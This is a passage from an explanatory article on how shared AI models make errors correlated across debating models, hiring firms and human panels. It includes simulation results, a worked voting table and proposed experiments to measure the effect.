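Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate groups of up to 10,000 models. For four of the eight models, the groups became confident in false claims, regardless of which members could communicate. A small bias is enough to cause this if it is consistent. If each round raises average confidence in a false claim by one percentage point, a group that starts at 30% will reach 100% after 70 rounds. The simulations were based on small models, and larger models in a short debate may behave differently. Still, a system that records each model's answer before the discussion would give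 readers better evidence than one that reports only the final consensus.

### When people on a panel ask the same model

Groups of people can lose their independence too. Contributors to Community Notes can ask Grok whether a post is true before they rate a note about it. If Grok gave both political camps the same wrong answer, bridging would not reliably catch the mistake, because the result would look like agreement between people who usually disagree.

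A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. Twenty firms offered the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have had none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since a few applicants may have been unsuitable. The models also made the decisions in the simulation, while people on a panel can overrule a model's advice.

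In a simple example, five people vote on yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time when working alone, but some of them copy one AI model's answer instead.

| People who copy the model | Majority is right if the model is right 80% of the time | Majority is right if the model is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| One | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Two | 89.6% | 96.8% |
| Three or more | 80.0% | 95.0% |

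Once three people copy the model, the panel's decision is always the model's answer. If the model is no better than the people, the panel is then no more accurate than one person working alone. A very accurate model makes the panel slightly more accurate than it was without AI, but the panel does best when only one or two members copy the model, because the others can still outvote them.

Real people don't copy every answer, but in the experiment with the invented AI system Theta, they agreed with 68% to 83% of its wrong answers. Panel members could stay more independent if they recorded their own judgments before consulting a model. They could also be given different sources, such as the election office's page for one person and the text of the law for another. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean is an independent check because it doesn't work by predicting text.

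### Experiments that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the effect on human panels by randomly assigning people to judge claims with no AI, with a shared model, or with a model that varied from person to person. The claims should include some that the models are known to get wrong. Two people would judge each claim independently, and the main result would be how often both accepted a false one. Each group would need to judge about 600 false claims to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 2.5%. The researchers should also report how often each person was right alone, since a model might improve individual judgments while making the panel's agreement less meaningful.

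A similar experiment could show why chatbots agree on wrong answers. Researchers would ask several current chatbots open-ended questions about facts that an official record can settle, such as registration deadlines. In one condition, all the chatbots would receive the same search results. In another, each would receive pages from different sources, and in a third they would answer without searching. If shared errors fell sharply when the sources differed, developers could make a panel of chatbots more reliable by giving each one different pages. If the errors remained, they would more likely come from training, and the panel would need a person or an official record to catch them.
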